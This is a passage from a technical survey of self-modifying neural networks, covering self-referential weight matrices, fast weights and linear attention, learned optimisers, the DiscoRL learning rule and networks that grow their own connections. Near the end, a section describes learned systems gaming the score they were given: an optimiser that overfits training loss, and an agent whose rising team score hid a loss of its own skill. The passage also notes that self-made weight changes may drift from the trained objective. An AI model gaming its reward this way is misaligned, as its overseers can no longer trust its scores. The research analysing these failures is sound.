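Finally, it updates itself:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \sigma(\beta_t)\,(v_t - \bar v_t)\,\phi(k_t)^{\top}$$

The function $\phi$ is the softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, and $\sigma$ maps the learning rate into the range from 0 to 1. The last line is the delta rule, which dates from 1960 and changes weights in proportion to the gap between a target and the current output. Here the network supplies the target, the input and the learning rate.

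A small example shows the self-reference. Suppose that inputs have two entries and the output has one. The full matrix then has six rows: one for the output, two each for the key and the query, and one for the learning rate. Consider only the output row, (1, 5), and the learning-rate row, (0, 2):

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 5 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Let $\phi(x)$ be (1, 0), which picks out the first column. The output is 1 and $\beta$ is 0, so $\sigma(\beta)$ is 0.5. Suppose the other four rows produce a key that also picks out the first column and a query that picks out the second. (The softmax can come as close to this as one likes.) The old value is then (1, 0), the new value is (5, 2), and their difference is (4, 2). Half of that goes into the first column:

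$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 5 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the network receives the same input again, the output is 3 instead of 1. The learning rate has also changed. $\beta$ is now 1, so $\sigma(\beta)$ is about 0.73 and the next update will be larger. The four rows for the key and query change by the same formula, so the next update may also be written to a different place.

Irie and colleagues gave each of the four blocks of rows its own learning rate and replaced a transformer's attention layers with such matrices. Gradient descent trains only the initial matrix, $W_0$.

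### What the experiments found

The most informative comparison is with DeltaNet, from *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021). DeltaNet also uses the delta rule to rewrite a matrix at every step, but a separate matrix, frozen after training, produces the keys, values, queries and learning rates. DeltaNet is therefore self-modifying but not self-referential, so the performance gap between the two models measures what self-reference adds.

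| Test | DeltaNet | Self-referential matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, one example per class (%) | 97.2 | 97.4 |
| Mini-ImageNet, one example per class (%) | 47.0 | 47.0 |
| Mini-ImageNet, five examples per class (%) | 62.7 | 61.4 |
| Changing task, Omniglot part (%) | 92.2 | 92.3 |
| Changing task, Mini-ImageNet part (%) | 50.4 | 53.3 |
| Six video games, unseen levels (score) | 18.6 | 20.0 |

The first three tests follow the same pattern as the Omniglot test of plastic networks, with five classes, so guessing scores 20%. Self-reference made no clear difference in these tests. On Mini-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, both models scored below the best specialised method, which reached 53.8% with one example and 67.1% with five.

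In the changing task, a stream of Omniglot characters switches without warning to photographs, and the network is told the correct label only after each answer. The self-referential model's accuracy was at chance (20.9%) on the first photograph of each class. By the tenth it reached 58.0%, against 54.8% for DeltaNet. Both models were difficult to train. In many configurations, they learned only to give an unused label to any new class, and never learned from the feedback.

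Irie and colleagues trained one agent on six games at once, with 200 levels of each, for 300 million steps. On unseen levels, the self-referential agent outscored an LSTM, which scored 15.7 despite having more trained weights (1.2 million against 968,000). A version of the self-referential network without self-modification scored 15.3. The self-referential agent's lead over DeltaNet, however, was smaller than the standard deviation of either score, about 1.8. Self-modification helped most when tasks competed. Agents with and without it did about equally well on Bigfish when trained only on that game, but when trained on all six, they scored 9.0 and 4.7 on it, respectively.

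Erasing the weight changes every 50 steps lowered the agent's score to 16.1, so the agent used changes that lasted longer than that. These changes still disappeared at the end of every episode. The agent also ran at about half the speed of the LSTM.

### Learning not to forget

A later study gave the self-referential matrix a harder job. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*, wanted it to find its own way to avoid catastrophic forgetting. People usually deal with forgetting by adding hand-designed penalties for changing important weights. Here the outer loop simply rewards remembering. The network reads examples of task A, which turn its initial matrix into $W_A$, and then examples of task B, which turn it into $W_{A,B}$. Gradient descent adjusts the initial matrix to lower the sum of three losses:

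$$L = L_A(W_A) + L_B(W_{A,B}) + L_A(W_{A,B})$$

The first two terms reward learning each task when it arrives, and the last rewards still performing well on A after learning B. Networks trained with the last term retained both tasks. When the researchers left it out, accuracy on A fell to chance once the network had learned B. This forgetting grew worse as training progressed, because the network overwrote old tasks more thoroughly as it got better at learning new ones.

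The main benchmark divides the ten handwritten digits of MNIST into five tasks of two digits each, which the network learns one after another without storing old examples. Irie and colleagues trained the outer loop on Omniglot and Mini-ImageNet, then tuned it on sequences of five Omniglot tasks. When the network only had to distinguish the two digits in a pair, its accuracy averaged 84.5% over the five tasks, compared with 71.0% for the best hand-designed method tested. When it had to identify the digit from all ten, it scored 84.3%, compared with 79.0% for an earlier meta-learned method and 19.5% for plain gradient descent. A network that trains on all the digits together reaches nearly 100%.

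The results were much weaker on colour photographs. Irie and colleagues placed self-referential layers on top of a large, frozen vision model and tested a simplified version of a standard benchmark, with five tasks of two classes each. The system scored 68.3%, while two methods that attach learned prompts to the same kind of vision model had scored 83.9% and 86.5% on the full, harder version. On one of the five tasks it scored only 67.6% even when it learned that task alone, so forgetting was not the only problem. Training had exposed the inner loop to too little variety. Since the same three losses could train any network that processes sequences, as Irie and colleagues point out, the good MNIST results are stronger evidence for the objective than for self-reference.

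### Whether it learns at every level at once

Schmidhuber wrote that such networks can change the way they change themselves, and the way they change that, and so on, "essentially without theoretical limits". The modern matrix has the same appeal. Another network could make DeltaNet more flexible by rewriting its frozen matrix, but that network's own weights would be frozen, a regress that a matrix avoids by rewriting itself.

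This is true of the wiring, but gradient descent still sets the initial weights, $W_0$, and people still choose the loss and the form of the update. The network controls what it writes, where and how strongly, but it always writes by the delta rule.

This form of update restricts how the matrix can change. Because the outputs of the softmax are positive and add up to 1, $v_t$ and $\bar v_t$ are both weighted averages of the columns the matrix already has. If the learning-rate row in the example had started as (0, 0), both averages would have been 0 in that row, and no experience could have changed it. Some such restriction is unavoidable, because a layer with 200 activations cannot specify 40,000 weight changes independently. Each activation has to help determine many of them.

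There is also little evidence that trained networks use the higher levels. An experiment would have to show that the way a network learns improves during its lifetime, and Irie and colleagues left such tests for future work. In the games, the learning rates stayed between 0.50 and 0.65, though they could have been anywhere from 0 to 1. This narrow range does not rule out higher-level learning, because the keys and queries also matter, but the researchers could not interpret those. They also noted that nothing guarantees the weight changes will keep serving the objective that the outer loop trained the network to meet.

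Later work has tended to restore some outside control. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts the self-referential part of a newer architecture called Hope to images, limits the update's step size because the unrestricted version was unstable. *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (2026) uses a modified self-referential matrix in a sampling program but leaves some weights to gradient descent. *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (2025) describes a similar history for networks that generate their successors' weights. Copying errors ruined some early networks after a few generations, and later designs became stable by copying part of the weights exactly.

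### Dropping the outer optimiser

Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, tried to do without gradient descent on the initial weights. They first showed that any self-referential network has an equivalent with frozen weights, because a large enough recurrent network can store the other network's changing weights in its activations and compute with them in the same way. If an outer loop sets the starting values in both cases, self-reference adds nothing to what a network can represent, although it may make good solutions easier to find. Without an outer loop, the frozen weights would get useful values only by luck, while a self-referential network could still produce useful weights itself.

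The method starts with one random network, which runs for 1,000 steps and rewrites its own weights as it goes. The program stores the result, picks a stored version to run next, and repeats. It picks better-performing versions far more often, so they get more running time and more descendants, but only the networks themselves change any weights.

In a task with two options, one always giving a reward of 1 and the other 0, self-modification found the right policy after about 40 rounds. Hill climbing, which replaces the self-made changes with random noise and keeps the best result, was just as fast. On Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, self-modification improved faster than hill climbing and learned to balance the pole for about 100 steps. Kirsch and Schmidhuber take this as a sign that selection favoured good ways of changing as well as good policies. In the last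 test, the two options swapped rewards at random moments. The networks learned to switch, but only if they received the reward as an input.

These are some of the easiest problems in reinforcement learning, and the networks had three layers of 32 units. Kirsch and Schmidhuber call their evaluation minimalistic. They also leave open whether their selection scheme is an outer optimiser. It is at least an outer loop, much like evolution, except that the networks produce their own mutations. A person still chose the reward, the architecture and the rule for allocating running time. The experiment shows that selection can replace gradient descent on very small problems, but not that a network can improve itself without an outer process.

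### Fast weights and linear attention

The equivalence with frozen networks has a practical counterpart in the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer computes a query, a key and a value for every word. (Strictly, it works on tokens, which may be parts of words.) To produce an output, it compares the current query with all the keys so far and adds up the values, weighted by how well their keys match. The standard version passes the matches through a softmax. Without the softmax, the output at step $t$ is

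$$y_t = \sum_{\tau \le t} v_\tau\,(k_\tau^{\top} q_t) = \Big(\sum_{\tau \le t} v_\tau k_\tau^{\top}\Big)\, q_t = W_t\, q_t, \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}$$

Suppose the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) come with the values 3 and 5, and the query is (1, 2). Linear attention, a simplified form of attention, gives 1 × 3 + 2 × 5 = 13. The network can also store the values in a weight matrix, (3 5), as they arrive and multiply it by the query, which gives the same result. The matrix is a set of fast weights of the kind Schmidhuber proposed in the early 1990s. Schlag and colleagues proved that linear attention is formally equivalent to those fast weights.

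The equivalence does not extend to the standard softmax, which is better at picking one item out of many, and basic linear transformers perform considerably worse. Newer models improve on them by changing the update rule. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) shows that several recent architectures differ mainly in this rule. For example, RetNet shrinks the old matrix by a constant factor at each step, while Mamba2 computes the factor from the input. Such models count as self-modifying, but an ordinary transformer, which does a very similar job by keeping a list of keys and values, does not. The distinction between changing weights and changing activations therefore depends partly on how one writes the arithmetic.

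### The objection from in-context learning, and the reply

If the distinction is that small, frozen models that learn in context may already provide much of what was expected from self-modification. Irie and Gershman point out that next-word prediction has the form meta-learning needs, because the model makes a prediction and is then given the right answer, across an enormous variety of texts. They also describe a construction by von Oswald and colleagues in which fixed slow weights make a linear transformer perform a step of gradient descent on the examples it reads. A model can thus run a familiar learning algorithm without any change to its trained weights.

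Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, extend the argument to blocks with standard attention. They show that the effect of the context on a transformer block is the same as that of a small change to the weights of the layer after attention. The algebra behind this is short. If the context shifts that layer's input from $a$ to $a + \delta$, then

$$W(a + \delta) = \Big(W + \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}\Big)\,a$$

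The right-hand side is a layer with altered weights that receives the original input. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to cover models trained on language. However, the identity supports the objection less than it seems to, because the altered weights depend on $a$, so each new query needs a different alteration, and the model stores none of them. The identity describes the effect of the context but does not show that anything like a learning rule produced that effect.

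The main reply to the objection is that in-context learning does not last. A standard transformer has a maximum context length, discards whatever falls outside it, and needs more memory and computation as the context grows. Fast weights take up the same space however long the input is. To imitate a self-referential network, a frozen one would also need enough activations to hold all the changing weights, so it would have to be far larger.

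A fixed size also limits memory, because a matrix whose keys have $d$ entries can keep at most $d$ associations fully separate. Fast weights alone do not solve the problem of persistence, since the slow weights that write them stay frozen. In the continual-learning study, Irie and colleagues present self-reference as a solution in principle, because if every weight can change, no slow weights remain for someone else to update. But they did not test the matrix over anything close to a lifetime. In sequences drawn from three image collections, it avoided catastrophic forgetting, but its accuracy on earlier tasks gradually declined as new ones arrived.

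## Learned optimisers and discovered learning rules, and why training them is hard

Most of the networks described so far had short lifetimes, after which their weight changes disappeared. Longer lifetimes make the outer loop much harder to run, and research on learned optimisers gives the clearest account of why. A learned optimiser is a network that produces the weight updates of another network, in place of a hand-designed rule such as gradient descent. It does not modify itself, since its own weights stay fixed while it works. But its outer loop, like that of a self-modifying network, has to determine how a small change to the way of learning affects the result of thousands of updates.

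In *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018) used an optimiser with only about 1,000 weights to train an image classifier with about 20,000 weights for 10,000 steps. For each classifier weight, the optimiser received the current slope of the loss, running averages of earlier slopes, the weight's value and the number of steps taken so far. It used these to compute a direction and a step size, and the program subtracted their product from the weight. The outer loop adjusted the optimiser to lower the classifier's average loss over the 10,000 steps.

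### Memory and time

Backpropagation needs the intermediate results of every inner step, as it does with the plastic networks. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) gives the memory required for $T$ inner steps as proportional to $T(A + W + V)$, where $A$ is the size of the activations, $W$ is the number of weights and $V$ is whatever else the inner optimiser stores. Checkpointing, a standard remedy, keeps only the weights and the optimiser's state from each step and recomputes the activations when needed. This reduces the requirement to $A + T(W + V)$, which still grows with the length of the lifetime.

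One of the language models in their tests had 306 million weights, and its inner optimiser was Adam, a popular hand-designed method that keeps two running averages per weight. Each checkpoint stores the weights and both averages, which take about 3.7 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Checkpoints for eight inner steps take 29 gigabytes, which fits on a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, but 10,000 steps would take 37 terabytes. Storing fewer checkpoints saves memory but requires more recomputation.

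Kemaev and colleagues found a more efficient way to compute the outer gradient, which is a gradient of a gradient. For large models, it cut the memory for activations by 90% or more and the running time by up to 25%. It does not reduce the memory needed for checkpoints, and their main tests covered only 2, 4 or 8 inner steps.

An outer step also takes a long time. Ordinary training needs only one batch of data for an update, but here the inner network has to train for a while before the outer loop can make one. Metz and colleagues made 5,000 outer updates, increasing the number of inner steps per update from 50 to 10,000. That comes to about 25 million inner steps for a single copy of the classifier, and they used 128 processors in parallel.

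### Gradients that explode or vanish

Even with unlimited memory, the gradient may be of no use. Metz and colleagues demonstrate this with the simplest possible learned optimiser, in which the step size $\eta$ is the only thing to learn. For a target network with a single weight $w$, the effect of $\eta$ on the weight after $T$ steps is

$$\frac{dw_T}{d\eta} = -\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\Big(\prod_{j=i+1}^{T-1}(1-\eta h_j)\Big)\, g_i$$

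where $g_i$ is the slope of the loss at step $i$ and $h_j$ is its curvature at step $j$. Each term in the sum follows the effect of one update through all the later ones, and each later update multiplies it by $1-\eta h_j$. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.1. In a valley of the loss with curvature 1, the factor is 0.9, because gradient descent draws nearby weights together. On a hump with curvature −1, the factor is 1.1, because it drives them apart. After 100 steps, a factor of 0.9 has shrunk the effect to about 0.00003 of its size, so the outer loop gets almost no information about early updates. A factor of 1.1 has multiplied it by about 14,000, and the early updates drown out everything else.

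An exploding gradient is often correct, because the outcome of training can be that sensitive to the optimiser's settings. Metz and colleagues trained a small network for 40 steps with 100 step sizes between 0.1469 and 0.1484, keeping all sources of randomness fixed. The runs began almost identically and ended with very different weights. When training is this sensitive, a plot of the final loss against an optimiser setting is a jagged line with near-vertical jumps, and its slope at one point is a poor guide to which settings give a lower loss.

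Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, identify this as chaos, the same sensitivity to small differences that limits weather forecasts. They found it in a simulated walking robot and a simulated material as well as in learned optimisers. Averaging over many noisy runs smooths the landscape, but the variation between gradients can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so the number of runs needed soon becomes impractical. The problem does not arise everywhere. Many directions in the optimiser's weight space were well behaved, and the researchers picked their illustration from ten candidates because it showed the instability well. Very small step sizes also avoid it, but then the inner network learns little. (Hope, a language model described later, has to remain stable in this sense while also training in parallel.)

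### Shorter lifetimes and random trials

The usual way to avoid both exploding gradients and high memory use is truncation, which cuts a lifetime into short pieces and backpropagates through each piece separately. This biases the outer loop's gradient, which leaves out any benefit that arrives after a piece ends. Metz and colleagues tested this in 2018 by learning the step size for Adam, starting from 0.001, close to the best value. With short pieces, the outer loop moved the step size away from the best value and the results got worse. The sum of the truncated gradients tended to point opposite to the true gradient. Pieces of 1,000 steps or more did better.

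Evolution strategies avoid backpropagation through the lifetime altogether. They add random changes $\epsilon_i$, of typical size $\sigma$, to the outer parameters $\theta$, run a lifetime with each changed version, and combine the $N$ resulting losses:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\epsilon_i\, L(\theta+\epsilon_i)$$

If the loss is $\theta^2$ and $\theta$ is 1, changes of +0.1 and −0.1 give losses of 1.21 and 0.81. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the formula returns (0.121 − 0.081)/0.02 = 2, which is the true slope. In effect, the method measures the slope of a smoothed version of the loss, without the jagged detail. But the estimate is noisy, and it gets worse as the number of outer parameters grows, because each trial returns only one number however many parameters there are.

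In the 2018 experiments, the variance of the backpropagated gradient was about five orders of magnitude below that of evolution strategies at the start of training and about twenty orders above it by the end. Metz and colleagues therefore averaged the two estimates, giving more weight to whichever had the lower variance at the time. Optimisers trained this way beat tuned versions of Adam on most new tasks of the same kind, measured in both running time and steps. Training with either estimate alone was less stable and gave worse results.

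Evolution strategies also become biased when they work on pieces of a lifetime. *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) corrected this by letting each changed copy continue its own lifetime from one piece to the next. The method adds up each copy's random changes so far and multiplies the loss on the current piece by that sum. A change in the first piece therefore still counts towards the gradient estimate if it lowers the loss only in the tenth. The table adapts the paper's comparison, with $T$ steps in a lifetime, $K$ in a piece and $N$ copies. For the evolution strategies, "unbiased" refers to the blurred loss.

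| Method | Inner steps per outer update | Stored states of the inner network | Unbiased | Blurs the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full backpropagation | $T$, forwards and backwards | $T$ | yes | no |
| Truncated backpropagation | $K$, forwards and backwards | $K$ | no | no |
| Evolution strategies | $N \times T$, forwards | $N$ | yes | yes |
| Truncated evolution strategies | $N \times K$, forwards | $N$ | no | yes |
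| Persistent evolution strategies | $N \times K$, forwards | $N$, plus $N$ sums of changes | yes | yes |

Any method that updates the outer parameters partway through a lifetime still has one inaccuracy, because older versions of those parameters produced the inner network's current state. Small outer steps reduce this error but slow training.

### VeLO and its compute bill

With remedies like these available, Metz, Harrison and colleagues at Google scaled up training. Their *VeLO* (2022) is a general-purpose optimiser trained on many kinds of network, from image classifiers to small transformers. On more than 14% of test tasks, it reached a given loss over 16 times faster than Adam with a tuned step size. It also usually did better than NAdamW, a variant of Adam, even when NAdamW was tuned with 1,000 trials per problem. Training VeLO took 4,000 months of computing time on TPUs, Google's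 AI chips.

VeLO did poorly on models much larger, or runs much longer, than those it was trained on. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), an independent evaluation on a different benchmark, reports that VeLO reduced the training loss no faster than its competitors. It also notes that a user must tell VeLO in advance how many steps the training will last, because its updates depend on the fraction remaining. A user can reasonably supply that number for a single training run, but not for a system meant to keep learning indefinitely.

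### Evolution against gradients in self-modifying networks

*Adaptive Reinforcement Learning through Evolving Self-Modifying Neural Networks* (Schmidgall, 2020) directly compares evolution with gradients for training self-modifying networks. A simulated four-legged robot with 12 joints had to run as fast as possible, and at the start of each session one randomly chosen leg stopped working. Schmidgall trained ordinary networks and networks with the simpler plasticity rule from *Backpropamine*, each type with both an evolution strategy and PPO, a standard gradient-based reinforcement learning algorithm. He tested five trained models of each kind over 100 episodes.

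The evolved self-modifying networks did best of the four. They also trained much faster, taking 214.8 minutes on an ordinary six-core processor, compared with 968.8 minutes for self-modifying networks trained with PPO. However, the comparison covers only one task and uses default settings for both algorithms. PPO and the evolution strategy also differ in how they explore, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of backpropagating through the weight changes. Evolution strategies generally need more experience than gradient methods, which matters less in a fast simulator than on a real robot.

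Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, found that evolution could handle far more outer parameters than one might expect. Their plastic networks began every lifetime with random weights, and evolution set a separate learning rule for each connection. Each rule had five coefficients, for a total of 61,440 for a walking robot and 456,640 for a simulated racing car. The robot evolved with an intact body and with a damaged right front leg. When tested with a damaged left front leg, which it had not had during evolution, the best plastic network walked 452 units and the best fixed network 68, although the plastic networks' results varied widely. On the intact body, the fixed network walked 1,604 units and the plastic one 1,051. Najarro and Risi evolved both kinds of network, so the comparison is evidence for plasticity on unfamiliar bodies but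 doesn't show how well gradient-based training would have worked.

Gradient descent can also train self-modifying networks for control. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Modifying Networks*, Chalvidal, Serre and VanRullen (2022) used it to train a single layer that repeatedly reads and rewrites its own weights at each time step. The layer learned maze and simulated motor tasks, although they note that generality is still the hardest property for such systems to achieve. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026), a survey of simulators that allow backpropagation, concludes that gradient-free methods can outperform gradients even when the gradients are computed correctly. For learned reinforcement learning algorithms, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a severe lack of comparisons between training methods in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*

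### A reinforcement learning rule discovered by gradient descent

The strongest success for learned learning rules used gradients. Most reinforcement learning algorithms use a formula designed by people to train an agent to predict its future reward. In DQN, the target for a prediction is the reward just received plus the discounted prediction for the next state. If the agent receives a reward of 1 and predicts 10 from the next state, and the discount is 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. Using a later prediction to correct an earlier one is called bootstrapping.

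Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, let an outer loop decide both what the agent should predict and how to learn from the predictions. They trained the rule only in toy environments, and agents that learned by it still achieved non-trivial scores on Atari video games. At Google DeepMind, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) then enlarged the approach in a paper published in *Nature*. Their rule, DiscoRL, is a network that reads a short stretch of an agent's experience, including its rewards and its own outputs. It returns targets for the agent's choice of actions and for two sets of predictions that have no meaning assigned in advance. Gradient descent moves the agent's outputs towards these targets:

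$$\text{loss} = D(\hat\pi, \pi) + D(\hat y, y) + D(\hat z, z) + \text{auxiliary terms}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $y$ and $z$ are the predictions, a hat marks a target, and $D$ measures the distance between an output and its target. In the outer loop, a large population of agents learns by the shared rule, each in its own environment. Gradient descent then adjusts the rule so that the agents earn more reward. The outer loop backpropagates through a window of agent updates rather than a whole lifetime, which introduces some truncation bias. It also uses the memory-saving techniques from Kemaev and colleagues.

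The first version, Disco57, was discovered using 57 Atari games. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the *Nature* paper, reports that it scored 13.86 on those games, averaged over the middle half of the results, on a scale where a human player scores 1. It outscored every published hand-designed rule, including MuZero, which plans ahead with a learned model of the game. The rule also worked in environments that weren't used to discover it. It beat existing methods on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and would have placed third in a 2021 competition on the dungeon game NetHack.

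A second version, Disco103, added ProcGen and a set of 3D environments to the discovery process. It did about as well as the first version on Atari and better on every other benchmark reported, and it reached human level on Crafter, a survival game. Oh and colleagues conclude that the rule improves with the number and diversity of environments, and they found that its discovered predictions anticipate large rewards and changes in the randomness of the agent's behaviour. Finding Disco103 took 2,048 TPU cores 60 hours, or about 123,000 core-hours. VeLO took 4,000 TPU-months, or about 2.9 million TPU-hours, so discovery on this scale now takes much less compute, although the two counts use different hardware units and the tasks differ.

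DiscoRL shows that an outer loop of gradient descent can find a general learning rule that beats the best human designs, which supports a large part of the argument in *Backpropamine*. It does not show that a network can keep improving its own rule, because the rule stays frozen while new agents learn with it. People also designed the agent's architecture, the distance measure and the outer loop, and the strongest results come from games with a fixed list of actions.

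The 2026 successors are smaller. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) replaced the human-made games with 16 whose dynamics and rewards come from random neural networks, which could potentially supply unlimited training environments. Discovery took about 616 GPU-hours. Gaspard then used each rule to train five new agents on six human-made tasks, for 4 million steps each. "Untrained" refers to the GREMLIN rule before discovery.

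| Task (average score, higher is better) | Untrained | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −498.7 | −227.1 | −97.2 | −82.5 |
| LunarLander | −184.6 | 47.4 | 93.7 | 188.2 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150.0 | 178.1 | 219.8 | 297.1 |
| Qbert | 160.8 | 281.9 | 873.6 | 409.0 |
| Seaquest | 74.9 | 189.5 | 440.5 | 388.5 |

Discovery on random games improved the rule on all six tasks, but DQN, which dates from 2015, still did better on every one. Disco103 beat DQN on only two. These agents were small and read the Atari console's memory instead of the screen, so the test conditions were very different from those in which Disco103 was discovered. The results suggest that a discovered rule's advantage depends on the kind of agent that uses it. Scores also varied widely between agents. On Space Invaders, three GREMLIN agents scored between 271 and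 284, and the other two scored 19 and 34.

### What the outer loop should reward

Each of these outer loops improved only the score it was given, such as a classifier's loss or the points in a game. In 2018, Metz and colleagues trained an optimiser to lower the loss on training images. It did so very quickly, but the resulting classifiers did poorly on new images. Scoring the optimiser on separate images fixed the problem. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) reports a less obvious case, in which an agent learned by the Disco103 rule alongside a partner that was also learning. In a short navigation experiment, the team's score rose by 1.066, which hid a decline in the agent's own skill. When paired again with the original, untrained partner, the agent did 0.119 worse than it had before any training.

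Researchers could correct both scores because they knew they wanted a good classifier or a competent agent. An open-ended system should become better at learning things that nobody has yet specified, and there is no agreed score for that. Performance on later tasks could serve as a substitute, but which system scores best depends on when performance is measured. Suppose one system scores 80 after 10,000 steps and never improves, while another scores 60 at that point and 95 after a million. An outer loop with lifetimes of 10,000 steps will select the first. Lifetimes of a million steps would correct this error, but they would require a hundred times the computation and make gradients harder to use, and some other system might overtake both after a billion steps.

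Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness does not supply the score either, because whether a system meets it depends on the observer and cannot be settled by any finite run. Some researchers try to avoid relying on a single score by keeping an archive of many variants, so that a variant that performs poorly now can still become the ancestor of a better one.

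## Networks that grow and remove their own connections

Even the self-referential weight matrix keeps the wiring that a person chose for it. It can strengthen or weaken existing connections, but it cannot add new ones. Neuroscientists use the term structural plasticity for the formation and removal of connections. A network that did this while running would literally be rewriting its connectivity. Researchers have built a few such networks, along with some that write the weights or design of a successor. Nearly all of them are tiny.

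### Why wiring is hard to learn

Gradient descent changes numbers in small steps, but a connection is either present or absent. One way round this is to give each possible connection a probability $p$ of being present, because the average loss changes smoothly with $p$:

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = p\,L_{\text{with}} + (1-p)\,L_{\text{without}}, \qquad \frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[L]}{dp} = L_{\text{with}} - L_{\text{without}}$$

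If the loss is 0.8 with the connection and 1.0 without it, the slope is −0.2 and $p$ should rise. But finding this slope takes two runs of the network, and the result holds for only one arrangement of the other connections. Ten neurons have 100 possible directed connections, counting those from a neuron to itself, so there are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible wirings. A program can try only a small sample of them, so its estimate of the slope is noisy.

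Engineers can avoid the problem by including every connection from the start and letting gradient descent push the useless weights towards zero. But this is ordinary training, and every connection uses memory and computation, even the useless ones.

Much of the case for rewiring comes from neuroscience. *A theoretical framework for learning through structural plasticity* (2023) cites simulations in which networks that rewire stored at least as much as densely connected ones. In other simulations it cites, networks that rewire learned faster and with less noise. Adult brains also rewire with experience and after injury, but according to *Rewiring of adult neural networks* (2026), nobody clearly understands how much this changes how they process information.

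*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets, 2026) gives more direct evidence that wiring limits what weight changes can achieve. The researchers grew 50,000 small controllers, one of which has 7 neurons and 13 connections, from random "genomes" of 54 numbers. These numbers govern simulated chemicals that make cells divide and send out connections. On the pole-balancing task CartPole, about 95% of the networks scored below 200 out of 500. The researchers then let the weights change during the task by a Hebbian rule and searched for the best settings for each network. The weak networks gained only 2.2 points on average, while those that had scored between 350 and 450 gained 60.6. Weight changes did little for badly wired networks, though a richer rule might have done more, since this one had only two settings for the whole network.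 The best settings also varied with the wiring, and using the same settings for all networks lost between 52% and 100% of the possible gain, depending on how good the networks were to begin with.

### Growth by a fixed rule

The simplest growing networks follow a rule that a person wrote. In *Self-Motivated Growing Neural Network for Adaptive Architecture via Local Structural Plasticity*, Jia and Zhou (2025) used gradient descent to train a small controller to imitate a larger expert network. During training, a separate module monitored the recent updates to each connection. If a connection's updates kept changing direction, the module added a neuron on a parallel path between the same two units. It also removed connections whose weights were small and had stopped changing.

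The controllers started with no hidden neurons and ended with an average of 84 parameters on CartPole and 140 on LunarLander, in which the agent lands a small rocket. Without pruning, they grew to 6,128 and 16,707 parameters and earned about the same reward. On LunarLander, the hardest of the three control tasks, a fixed network with twice as many parameters scored slightly higher than the growing one. The main benefit of growth there was that nobody had to choose the network's size.

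A new neuron can disrupt a network that already works. Jia and Zhou limited the disruption by giving new paths very small weights. *FlowGenesis* (Kazanskii, 2026) instead splits an existing neuron in two. The new neuron gets nearly the same incoming weights as the original, and the two share the original's outgoing weight equally. For example, a neuron with activity 0.8 and an outgoing weight of 0.6 contributes 0.48. After the split, each neuron contributes 0.24, so the total is unchanged. Small random differences then let the two neurons specialise. In both systems, the network's activity or learning triggers a change, but people set the thresholds.

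### Lifelong Neural Developmental Programs

In *Evolving Self-Assembling Neural Networks*, Plantec, Pedersen and colleagues (2024) replaced the hand-written criterion with a learned one. Their Lifelong Neural Developmental Program extends an earlier design in which a network grew before its task began and then stayed unchanged. The new version has a fixed number of neurons, either 32 or 64, but connections can appear and disappear throughout the network's lifetime.

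Each neuron has a state of 8 numbers and each connection a state of 4, the first of which is its weight. The program repeats four operations:

1. It sets the input neurons to the current observation and computes new activities from the weights.
2. It updates each neuron's state from its old state, its activity, its number of connections and information about the other neurons.
3. It updates each connection's state, and therefore its weight, from the states and activities of the two neurons it joins and the latest reward.
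4. It adds and removes connections at random, with probabilities that two small networks, $f^+$ and $f^-$, compute from the neuron states $h$ and the connection states $e$:

$$P(\text{add } i \to j) = f^+(h_i, h_j), \qquad P(\text{remove } i \to j) = f^-(e_{ij})$$

If $f^+$ returns 0.02 for an unconnected pair, for example, a connection between them will appear after 50 steps on average.

All neurons share one update rule and all connections share another, so the program has only 1,854 trained parameters, however large the network. Plantec and colleagues describe the computations as local, but a neuron's update can depend on the state of the whole network. The parameters are trained with an evolution strategy, which needs only a final score, so the discrete steps cause no special difficulty. The parameters stay fixed within a lifetime, so the network can change its wiring but not the rules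 that govern those changes.

At the start of a lifetime, nothing tells the network which input neuron carries which signal or what each output neuron does. Some versions begin with 100 steps of development without any task or reward. During this time the input neurons receive spontaneous activity, a random signal that keeps drifting back towards an average $\mu$:

$$o_{t+1} = o_t + \alpha(\mu - o_t) + \text{noise}$$

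Evolution also tunes the signal's average, the strength of the pull $\alpha$ and the pattern of the noise, so the signal can help the network tell its inputs apart. When the task begins, the same growth rules keep running, but with real observations and rewards.

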